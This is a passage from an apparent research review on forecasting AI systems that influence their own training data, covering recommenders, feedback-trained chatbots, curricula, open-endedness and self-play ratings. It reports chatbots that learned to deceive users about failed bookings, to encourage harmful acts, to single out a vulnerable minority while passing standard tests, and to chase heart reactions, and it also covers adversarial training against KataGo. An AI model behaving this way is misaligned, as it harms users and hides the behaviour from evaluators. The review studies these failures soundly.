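Real users may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences, which the news simulation doesn't allow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes separate caps on how far preferences may move in a single step and in total. It measures this movement against what would have happened under a baseline policy, so an operator would have to estimate how the same people would have developed without the system.

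People can serve as the outer loop instead of an algorithm. For example, a company might train each version of a recommender only to predict the next click, then keep whichever version has the best engagement after a month. If each version has its own group of users for that month, the comparison favors versions that make their users easier to please. Reassigning users every day would work like context swapping, and might fail for the same reason.

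### Language models trained on users' ratings

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings can raise its score by influencing the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on ratings from users played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In each round, the chatbot talked to the users, and training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

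The chatbot had undergone safety training and behaved well in most settings at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and it agreed with extreme political views. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

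Most of these settings differ from Krueger and colleagues' tests. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot wrote a single reply and received a rating, so it gained by pleasing the user, not by changing a later input. The closest match is a setting in which an undecided user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot's first reply influenced the user's decision, and users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic. Harmful behaviour did not clearly increase when they trained over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, which they attribute to unstable training.

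Their most important result for forecasters is that the chatbot learned to target a small minority of users. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Even if it had harmed all of these users, the failure rate across all users would have been only 2%, and a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity found no difference from the original model.

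Attempts to prevent the behaviour could make it harder to detect. When up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, but scores on the standard tests improved. In the booking setting, a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, which a forecaster who counted lies would have recorded as an improvement, but it learned to talk users out of making bookings instead.

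Meta has tried training a chatbot on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, which about one in a thousand did. They first used the model to forecast how hearts would change when a new version of the chatbot was released. Across ten versions not trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score for replies to the same 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change after release.

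They then used the same score as a training reward and compared versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the score and by 28% with a larger one, so the forecasts correctly predicted the increase and which version would gain more. But the chatbot also began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation. Offline scores for helpfulness and safety fell. A forecast can therefore correctly predict that training will increase hearts without predicting how the chatbot will get them. The correlation of 0.95 came from versions without that training, so it can't show how accurate the forecasts would remain under stronger optimisation.

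Researchers still disagree about how much training on human feedback causes sycophancy in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism by which flaws in people's feedback lead a model to put agreement ahead of accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the findings conflict partly because of how studies measure sycophancy. Studies often count how many answers a model changes when a user disagrees. That number depends on how strongly the user's claim sways the model and how firmly the model held its answer, and later training mostly changes the second.

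### Would a pure predictor do the same?

In 2019, contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, debated whether a system trained only to predict would learn to make its future inputs easier to predict. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) argued that it would not by default. An ordinary learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data, and gradient descent doesn't account for how a prediction will affect later data.

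In the comments, Lukas Finnveden replied that if training scored predictors on what happened after each forecast, it would favour those whose forecasts come true. The two eventually realised that they disagreed because they had different kinds of training in mind. Maxwell meant training on a fixed set of past data, which predictions cannot affect, and considered Finnveden's version closer to reinforcement learning. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that the training method matters even when predictions affect later data, since plain gradient descent passed their supervised test but population-based training often failed it.

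A predictor can also drift towards predictable outcomes without any incentive to do so. In an example Vanessa Kosoy gave in the same discussion, A happens 99% of the time when the system predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The system assumes that A has some fixed frequency and predicts A as often as it believes A occurs. Because A follows only 99% of A predictions, the system predicts A less and less often and ends up always predicting B, the only performatively stable forecast here.

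The drift can be extremely slow. If the system averages over all past outcomes, halving its share of A predictions takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as have already passed. If it instead predicts in large batches and uses only the latest batch's outcomes, the share halves about every 69 batches.

Language models are first trained only to predict existing text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this stage "consequence-blind" because the training text doesn't depend on anything the model does. While predicting the next word, the model may still compute information that helps it predict later ones, but it can't make the text easier to predict by changing its predictions.

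Exceptions are difficult to identify. *Steering Behaviour* reports a model that became less likely to write "A" when "A" would commit it to swearing later, and interprets this as giving up accuracy now for accuracy later. But a pure predictor could behave the same way if the prompt describes a polite assistant, because a polite assistant is unlikely to write "A" when it leads to swearing.

After this first stage, developers train models on their own role in conversations, often by scoring whole replies. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Each of five chatbots trained this way had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading other chatbots' replies to the same questions. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest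 at about 70 billion. It was also almost absent in a 70-billion-parameter model without the later training.

A model that recognises its own text has some of the information it would need to exploit its influence on later inputs. G. and Lindsey did not test whether models exploit this influence. In a model whose training stages they compared, the effect first appeared after training on fixed example conversations, so a model can acquire it without being trained on the consequences of its own replies.

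## Experiments on agents that generate their own training tasks

An agent soon masters a fixed set of training tasks, so developers often use an adaptive curriculum instead. The curriculum deliberately shifts the training data, usually towards cases the agent finds hard. The agent may then learn to act as if hard cases were common, and its training scores become a poor guide to how it will do on ordinary ones.

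### Setting tasks by regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) treats the choice of tasks as a game between a teacher and a student. The developer supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. The teacher sets the parameters, and the student learns to solve the resulting task.

Two simple kinds of teacher work badly. One that places walls at random rarely builds anything like a maze. One that earns a reward whenever the student fails learns to build mazes with no path to the goal, which teach the student nothing. Dennis and colleagues instead reward the teacher for the student's regret. If θ stands for the task's parameters, then

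regret(θ) = best achievable score on θ − student's score on θ.

Regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the student's score, is zero on an impossible maze, because no agent can score on it, and on a maze the student has mastered. The best achievable score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues train a second agent on the same mazes and use its score instead. If faster solutions score higher, the teacher's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the student can't, so the mazes get harder as the student improves.

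The method can be seen as a game in which the teacher and the second agent are one player trying to raise regret, and the student is an opponent trying to lower it. If neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the minimax theorem implies that no other student would have a lower worst-case regret. If that regret is 5 points, for example, the student scores within 5 points of the best possible on every maze the teacher could build. Unlike most statistical forecasts, this guarantee doesn't depend on which mix of those mazes the student meets later.

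A stronger guarantee applies if a single student could succeed on every solvable task and the gap between successful and failing scores is larger than the spread of scores within either group. A student that minimizes its worst-case regret then succeeds on every solvable task.

Both guarantees apply at an equilibrium that training may never reach, and they require the second agent to play as well as possible. If both agents fail on some kind of maze, the measured regret is zero and the teacher gets no reward for building more of them. In the experiments, students trained on regret solved a hand-designed labyrinth in only 40% of trials and a hand-designed maze in only 18%, although both have a solution. They still did better than students whose teacher was rewarded when they failed, who managed 10% and 0%, and students trained on random mazes, who solved neither.

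### When a biased curriculum does no harm

The best achievable score on a task is that of an agent that knows the task's parameters. A deployed student agent often doesn't know them and has to act on what is likely. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) show in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* that a curriculum can teach the wrong behaviour in such cases, a problem they call curriculum-induced covariate shift.

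Let τ be everything the student has seen and done so far in a task. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each setting of the hidden parameter is

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) · P(τ | θ).

The simulator fixes P(τ | θ), the chance of seeing τ under each setting. The curriculum changes only P(θ), how often each setting occurs. The student's best action depends on P(θ | τ), so a biased curriculum does no harm if P(θ | τ) stays the same when P(θ) changes. Two conditions together ensure this:

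- What the student has seen identifies θ. If τ could have occurred under only one setting, that setting has probability 1 however rare it was beforehand.
- The curriculum includes every setting that occurs in deployment. A student that never practised on a setting may act badly when it meets one.

Suppose 5% of roads are icy, and a warning light comes on for 90% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. When the light is on, the chance of ice is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. In a curriculum where half the roads are icy, that chance is 90%, so a student trained on it would react to the light far too strongly on real roads. If the warning light were perfect, the chance of ice would be 100% in both cases, and the extra icy roads in the curriculum would do no harm.

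This result is about the student's behaviour, and the student's average score can still change with the mix of tasks even if both conditions hold, just as the agent's failure rate changed when it took action B more often. A forecaster who knows the mix of tasks in deployment can correct for this by reweighting the training record.

### How a curriculum can reverse the right answer

To demonstrate the problem, Jiang and colleagues built a game in which the student crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each game, and the student can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3 points, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. In the true distribution, the apple is correct 70% of the time.

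A student that always eats the apple averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points, and one that always eats the banana averages 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The two are equal when the apple is correct in 10/13 of games, or about 77%. A curriculum that pushes the share above this level reverses the right answer:

| Share of games in which the apple is correct | Always apple | Always banana |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
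| 70% (true distribution) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 77% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.0 |

If the curriculum settled at 90%, the student would learn to eat the apple, and a developer would forecast 2.7 points from its training record. In use, the student would average 2.1, and the developer would have no sign that eating the banana would have earned 3.0.

Minimising worst-case regret doesn't solve this. A student that eats the banana with probability p has a regret of 3p when the apple is correct and 10(1 − p) when the banana is. Its worst-case regret is lowest at p = 10/13, where both values are about 2.3. This student averages about 2.8 points on the true distribution, 0.2 fewer than a student that maximises its average score there.

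The teacher kept changing which fruit was usually correct, because each change raised the student's regret. Students trained this way scored worst. Students trained on random games averaged about 1 point, because they struggled to get through the rooms. Students did best when the teacher chose the rooms but the share of games in which the apple was correct stayed fixed at 70%. These students learned to eat the banana whenever they completed a game. The teacher's curriculum harmed students less when the apple's true share was 50% or 30%, since the teacher then had to move the share further to change which fruit the student should eat.

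### Driving on hidden ice

Fixing the hidden parameter at its true frequency is a drawback if the student needs practice on rare settings. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a simulated racing car that can't see black ice. Each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which averages about 6%. A car on an icy tile can neither brake nor accelerate. They trained cars on random tracks and tested them on models of Formula 1 circuits. Cars score higher by covering more distance and driving faster.

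| Ice on the test track | Random tasks | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum with ice at its true rate | Corrected curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

The uncorrected curriculum contained too little ice. Regret grows with the score at stake, and Jiang and colleagues think the teacher chose dry tracks more often because cars can score more on them. A forecaster who reasoned only that teachers favour hard tasks would have wrongly predicted too much ice and overcautious drivers.

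On the true distribution, the car trained with ice drawn at its true rate did as well as the car trained with the full correction (618 against 616). The correction helped on very icy tracks. At 40% ice, the corrected car scored 195 and the other scored 75. Such tracks are rare, since a Beta(1, 15) distribution gives an ice rate above 40% on only about one track in 2,100. A developer who tested both cars on 1,000 random tracks would probably see none that icy, and would forecast the same performance for both.

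The correction lets the teacher choose icy tracks but changes what the car learns from them. At each step, the training program copies the car's position and speed into a second simulator. It then redraws the ice on the rest of the track based on what a car in deployment should expect, given the tiles it has already crossed. The car takes its action in this second simulator and learns from the result.

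For example, suppose the car has crossed 20 tiles and 8 were icy. Updating the Beta(1, 15) prior gives Beta(9, 27), so the program redraws the remaining tiles with an average ice rate of 25%. The teacher may have made 60% of the track icy, but the car learns what to do on a track that has been 40% icy so far and will probably be less icy from now on, so it practices in a rare situation without learning to treat it as common.

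The method needs a simulator that the developer can reset to any state and the true distribution of the hidden parameter, or at least samples from which to estimate it. Jiang and colleagues gave it a perfect simulator and the exact distribution, so they tested it under ideal conditions. If deploying the agent changes the true distribution, as when other drivers react to self-driving cars, the developer doesn't have the changed distribution at training time.

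### A definition of open-endedness

The mazes and racetracks come from simulators with a limited number of settings, so a teacher eventually runs out of new tasks. Some researchers want systems that never run out. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define such a system by how well an observer can forecast it.

The system produces a sequence of artefacts, which might be tasks, programs or successive versions of an agent. The observer studies everything up to time t and forecasts the artefact at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of that forecast. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

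- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However far ahead the observer looks, something harder to forecast lies further on.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). A longer history always improves the forecast of a given artefact.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a television that shows random static. An observer can learn the statistics of the static, but after that the forecast error stays constant, so the system isn't novel. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the system stays novel but isn't learnable, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

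This definition of open-endedness depends on the observer, the measure of error and how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent trained on a curriculum drawn from 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world, counts as open-ended only for about the first month of training, because its new abilities then began to level off. The definition also includes AlphaGo, the Go program, when the observers are human players, but excludes language models trained on a fixed body of text.

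The novelty condition doesn't specify how fast forecasts get worse. An error that rises from 0.10 towards 0.11 without ever reaching it satisfies the condition, and so does an error that doubles every day. A forecaster who knows only that a system is open-ended therefore can't work out how far ahead forecasts will be useful.

### Does unpredictable output mean unpredictable risk?

Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that because such systems are "inherently unpredictable", people are less able to anticipate harmful outcomes. They start from the novelty condition, which implies that an observer will give lower and lower probabilities to some future artefacts. For example, a system that makes scientific discoveries might produce harmless ones for years and then one that helps somebody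 build a biological weapon.

The step from output to risk doesn't follow from the definition. Consider a number that starts at 0 and changes at each step by a random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best forecast of its value at time T is its value at time t, and the expected squared error is T − t. This error grows with T and shrinks as t increases, so the sequence meets both conditions for open-endedness. Whether its risk is predictable depends on what counts as harm:

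| Steps ahead | Typical forecast error | Chance that the next change exceeds 3 | Chance that the number is beyond ±30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 900 | 30 | 0.3% | 32% |

Here "exceeds 3" means a change of more than 3 in either direction. If such a change causes harm, the risk per step stays constant, even though the number itself becomes harder to forecast over time. If harm comes from the number going beyond ±30, the risk rises with time, but the forecaster can still calculate it in advance. Both calculations require knowing how the steps behave. For a real system, the forecaster has to learn this from past behavior, which may not be representative of future behavior.

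Sheth and colleagues define harm separately from novelty. They define the risk of a future artefact as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at time t. They say safety certification fails if one artefact has an acceptable risk and a later one doesn't. But both risks are estimates made at time t, so the observer has already forecast the danger. A failure is more serious if the estimated risk stays low and the actual harm is high. That can happen if the observer's estimates are poorly calibrated, which the novelty condition neither implies nor rules out.

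The outcome of an agent's behavior can be easier to predict than its individual outputs. AlphaGo played moves that professionals considered very unlikely, but they could reasonably have forecast that it would win. A weapon-related discovery is harder to forecast because the harm depends on what is discovered. If no earlier discovery was dangerous, there are no examples from which to estimate how often dangerous ones occur or what they look like.

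Developers can sometimes limit the harm a system does without forecasting its output. In *Absolute Zero*, a language model writes and solves its own programming problems, and the system rejects any proposed program that uses certain packages capable of damaging the computer. If the filter works, no accepted program will use those packages, but a program could still do harm without them.

Sheth and colleagues also describe an agent that began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the software that compresses the agent's memory had discarded that instruction. This failure didn't depend on the agent producing anything novel. A developer could estimate how often it happens by running many agents until their memories fill up.

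Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, are more cautious about the claim. They say that predicting the results of an open-ended search from its starting conditions "may seem intractable", but that such a search may have higher-level regularities. The evidence they cite from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations by selecting for tameness, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

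They also propose measuring predictability by running the system for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue separately with different random numbers. If the copies end up alike, the outcome was predictable from the point where they split.

The same experiment could provide a risk forecast. Suppose a developer runs 20 trial copies and treats the real run as the 21st. If all 21 start from the same state and differ only in their random numbers, their results are exchangeable. The chance that the real run turns out worse than every trial is then at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. This bound holds no matter how much each copy changes its own training data, because the trials include that effect.

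If a disaster occurs in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 trials will show it. The trials also take about 20 times as much computation as a single run, and they must take place in the same environment as the real one. A developer can do this with a system confined to a simulator, but can't rerun a city's reactions to a system already in use.

### Language models that write their own problems

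Recent experiments with language models make it possible to check which parts of such a process are predictable. In *Absolute Zero*, the model attempts each proposed problem several times. Its reward for writing the problem is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if all of them fail. If the true chance of success is s and the model makes n attempts, the expected reward is

(1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ.

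With eight attempts per problem, the expected reward is highest when the model's probability of solving the problem, s, is about 0.26. A model that fully optimised the reward would therefore keep writing problems that it solves about a quarter of the time, however capable it became. Its success rate on its own problems would be easy to forecast but would not measure its progress.

Measuring progress requires holding either the problems or the solver fixed. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave a trained model of this type 800 problems written at different stages of its training. The later problems were harder, as expected from the reward rule. A reward that instead peaked at a 50% success rate lowered final accuracy by 2%, so predicting the problems' difficulty wasn't enough to predict which reward would lead to the highest accuracy.

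*Absolute Zero* measured progress on standard tests of coding and mathematics. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models, the average score rose by 5.7 points for the one with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, whereas a forecast based on the Qwen trend would have been more than 10. Even within the Qwen family, the smallest model stopped improving on tasks like its training problems after about 200 steps, while the larger two continued to improve.

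The Llama model also occasionally wrote reasoning that the researchers found alarming. They called this the "uh-oh moment" and recommended more work on safety. The training reward covered only programming problems and answer format, and a forecast of test scores would not have predicted this reasoning.

#### How far self-written problems can take a model

Chae and colleagues argue that training of this kind can't take a model beyond what its original version could do. They compared models before and after training by the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better when k was small. When k was large, the original models did slightly better, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly made the models produce solutions they could already find more often. The theoretical argument is that a model can learn only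 from solutions it produces, so it can't learn one to which it gives no probability. Language models give most texts some small probability, so the practical limit depends on how many attempts a developer can run.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran the process for much longer. Their target was a fixed set of 3,323 mathematics problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. For each unsolved problem, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a simpler related problem, and another copy tried to solve both. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems left 1,346 of them unsolved after 4 million attempts. The new method had solved almost 10% of those after 8 million attempts. Some of the difference may come from the extra attempts, but the new method clearly got past the original model's apparent limit.

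#### Smooth curves on fixed tests

Bailey and colleagues also forecast where the process would end. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of target problems solved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ),

where C is the number of attempts, R₀ the starting share and A the eventual ceiling. C_mid and B set the position and steepness of the curve. When they removed the last 30% of the data and fitted the curve again, the ceiling fell by only 1.6%. The forecast was therefore stable, but nobody has run the process long enough to observe the real ceiling. The measure also helps to make the curve smooth. It counts a problem as solved for good after one success, so it can't fall even if the model forgets how to solve it. The model's success rate with eight fresh attempts also rose steadily, which suggests that forgetting wasn't a serious problem here.

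Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, found similar regularity in models that started with no knowledge at all. A generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and a learner practises predicting the output, one byte at a time. Neither model trains on natural data. The learner's error on ordinary text, images, music and speech nevertheless fell as training used more computing power C, following the curve

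L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where E is the error that remains however much computing power is used, and A and α are fitted constants.

A generator that picked programs at random from the same language improved the learner much more slowly and almost never found familiar mathematical sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found no program for the Fibonacci numbers among 164 million random programs, whereas the trained generator had written one by round 512. A forecast based on random search would have put the expected wait for that program at more than 53,000 rounds.

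The evidence that the curve is predictable is weaker than the curve's smoothness suggests. Cowsik and colleagues fitted it to completed runs and kept only those that did better than every run that used less compute, which guarantees a falling curve. They also chose some training settings based on how well those settings worked on web text and DNA. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than many language models in use.

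In both experiments, the smooth curves describe performance on tests that stayed the same while the training problems changed. The forecasters needed only a stable relationship between the amount of training and the test score, so they didn't have to predict which problems the model would write.

#### A change that the curve barely shows

The content of the problems was less stable. A problem-writer rewarded for difficulty can produce problems that are hard but useless. Cowsik and colleagues decided against rewarding difficulty because a program can make its output harder to predict just by adding random bytes. They instead rewarded programs whose lessons pointed in the same direction as the learner's recent progress.

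Bailey and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they ran their method without the Guide, a third copy of the model that scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. After about 4 million attempts, the problem-writer began to produce many more solvable problems, but most of these had long conclusions made of several statements joined by "or". The share of such problems rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the target set, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as the target set's.

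The solve rate hardly reflected the collapse in the training problems. Its fitted ceiling was 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it, a gap not much larger than the change in the ceiling from removing the end of the run. A forecaster who followed only the solve rate would have predicted it fairly well and missed the collapse. Counting the problems with "or" in their conclusions would have revealed it, but someone would first have had to read enough problems to know what to count.

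## Self-play ratings tested against new opponents

Like the card-playing agents in the first section, any game-playing agent has a score that depends on its opponent, so there is no fixed test. Developers usually combine results against many opponents into an Elo rating, a single number originally used to rank chess players. The rating is a statistical forecast, since the gap between two players' ratings implies a probability that one will beat the other. Such forecasts have worked well among agents trained by self-play, but have failed badly when somebody trained a new opponent specifically to beat one of those agents.

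### From ratings to win probabilities

Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 120 points gives 67%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

The Elo rating is a logarithmic form of the Bradley–Terry model, as Neumann and Gros (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each player a strength γ and sets the first player's expected score at γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). The Elo rating is 400·log₁₀ γ. Odds therefore multiply, so if A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A should be a 4-to-1 favourite over C and win 80% of their games. This lets a forecaster predict a match between players who have never met, provided that one number describes each player's strength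 against every opponent.

In a non-transitive game, it isn't. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. A forecaster who has seen only the games A played against B and B played against C would get the third pairing almost exactly backwards:

| Pairing | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 90% |
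| B beats C | 90% | 90% |
| A beats C | 98.8% | 10% |

Adding games between A and C doesn't correct the ratings. If all three pairs play equally often, each player wins half its games and all three get the same rating. The forecast is then 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 40 percentage points however many games they play.

### Hex, and the value of twice the compute

Most of the evidence for these forecasts comes from AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns board games entirely through self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead and pick a better move. The network then learns to imitate the search and to predict the winners of its own games.

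Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against one another and recorded the best rating reached with each amount of compute. Between random play and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

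Jones summarises this as a rule that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of their games. The rule is slightly conservative, because two thirds corresponds to a gap of 120 Elo points, while a slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute gives 150 points for a doubling, or a win rate of 70%. He also describes a simple process that would produce exactly two thirds, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. This is the Bradley–Terry model with strength equal to compute, so it is transitive by construction.

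Jones's more ambitious forecast used curves fitted only to smaller boards to predict results on larger ones, and the prediction error fell exponentially as he added boards to the fit. The compute needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step in board size. Jones checked this up to 9×9, the largest board on which the program MoHex can play perfectly and so provide a fixed reference point.

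Jones worried that non-transitive play might have distorted the curves, so he rated every agent again using only its games against a single top-rated agent. The results were noisier but had the same shape, with a slope of about 600 points instead of 510. This rules out averaging over a changing pool of opponents as the source of the curves. The agents could still have a hidden weakness, because the top-rated agent came from the same training method and wasn't trained to find one. His best agents also played evenly with MoHex over 128 games, but even a perfect opponent tests only the positions that arise in its games.

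### Power laws in other games, and two reversals

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five pieces. Playing strength γ grew as a power of the number of network parameters, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. It also grew as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games, so doubling the compute gives a win rate of about 59%, noticeably lower than in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the games differ, though they mention that Jones varied the depth of his networks and they did not. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the two-thirds rule holds in a new game.

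These power laws describe agents until they approach perfect play, and most are fits to completed runs, but one relationship was tested. If strength grows as parameters to the power 0.88 and as compute to the power 0.55, the best network size for a given compute budget should grow as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. The observed sizes matched that slope. Neumann and Gros also extended the line to the original AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that those networks may have been up to a hundred times too small. They did not check this extrapolation, which involves different games and a different kind of network.

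If all the players in a pool use similar strategies, their ratings may be of little use for predicting results against other players. To check for this, the study used new opponents built from a program that solves Connect Four, with various amounts of randomness added to make some of them weak. Ratings based only on games involving these opponents gave almost the same exponent. This is better evidence than a rating from self-play alone because the new opponents did not learn from AlphaZero, although they did not adapt to its weaknesses either.

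The power laws broke down in two other games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), ratings in Checkers and in Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, rose steadily with network size and then fell. A line fitted to the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted that ratings would keep rising. The agents had not reached perfect play, since other Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

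In their earlier paper, Neumann and Gros suspected the way the Oware board was encoded. Their later explanation is the mix of positions that self-play generates. In both games, pieces leave the board as play goes on, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions make up an unusually large share of the common training data. The larger Oware networks judged these late positions better than smaller networks did, but judged openings worse, and openings matter more for winning.

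The largest Oware network first learned the openings and later lost some of that knowledge. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that this happens because the value of an opening position changes as the agents' play changes, while the value of a nearly finished game stays fixed. If they are right, self-induced shift caused the loss. The evidence is clearer for Oware than for Checkers.

### Ratings for agents without opponents

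Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, applied the same kind of rating to agents that play alone in Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. Every agent played the same 1,024 levels. The researchers compared each pair of agents on each level, counted the higher scorer as the winner, and calculated the ratings from these imaginary matches.

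They fitted a straight line to the best ratings at training budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, then checked it at ten and a hundred times the largest of these budgets:

| Game | Compute beyond the fitted range | Forecast rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

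The forecast errors at ten times the compute equal about 6 percentage points in win rate. At a hundred times, they equal about 11, so an agent as strong as forecast would beat the real one 61% of the time instead of 50%. Ratings extrapolated much better than average game scores, which can jump when an agent learns to reach a new source of points.

In Craftax, the line predicted the rating more accurately than the rate of improvement. It predicted a gain of 224 points from the last tenfold increase in compute, but agents of the size that Zheng and colleagues' method recommended gained only 123. A forecast for another tenfold increase could therefore be much further off, though one smaller gain than predicted doesn't establish that the line is bending.

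At smaller budgets, the best model size in Craftax shrank at one point as the budget grew. A larger network did better at 10¹⁴ operations, a smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents changed what they were practising. The agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon where they could earn more points, and stopped fighting on the way. Replacing one skill with another would not have required a larger network, and the smaller one could play more games on the same budget. The researchers left the 10¹⁴ budget out of their Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

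The levels in these games don't respond to the agent's weaknesses, so this study leaves out the most important problem for competitive play. Zheng and colleagues also point out that a rating within a closed league doesn't directly measure performance on the task. Their largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the game's standard measure, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%, but nobody could have predicted that score from the forecast rating of 2,267.

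### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for Go, a game in which players surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. It learns by self-play in the same way as AlphaZero. Its search before each move is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

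Researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and planned around them, but it had no access to the network's weights. At first it would have lost every game against the frozen copy, so the researchers started it against older, weaker versions and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

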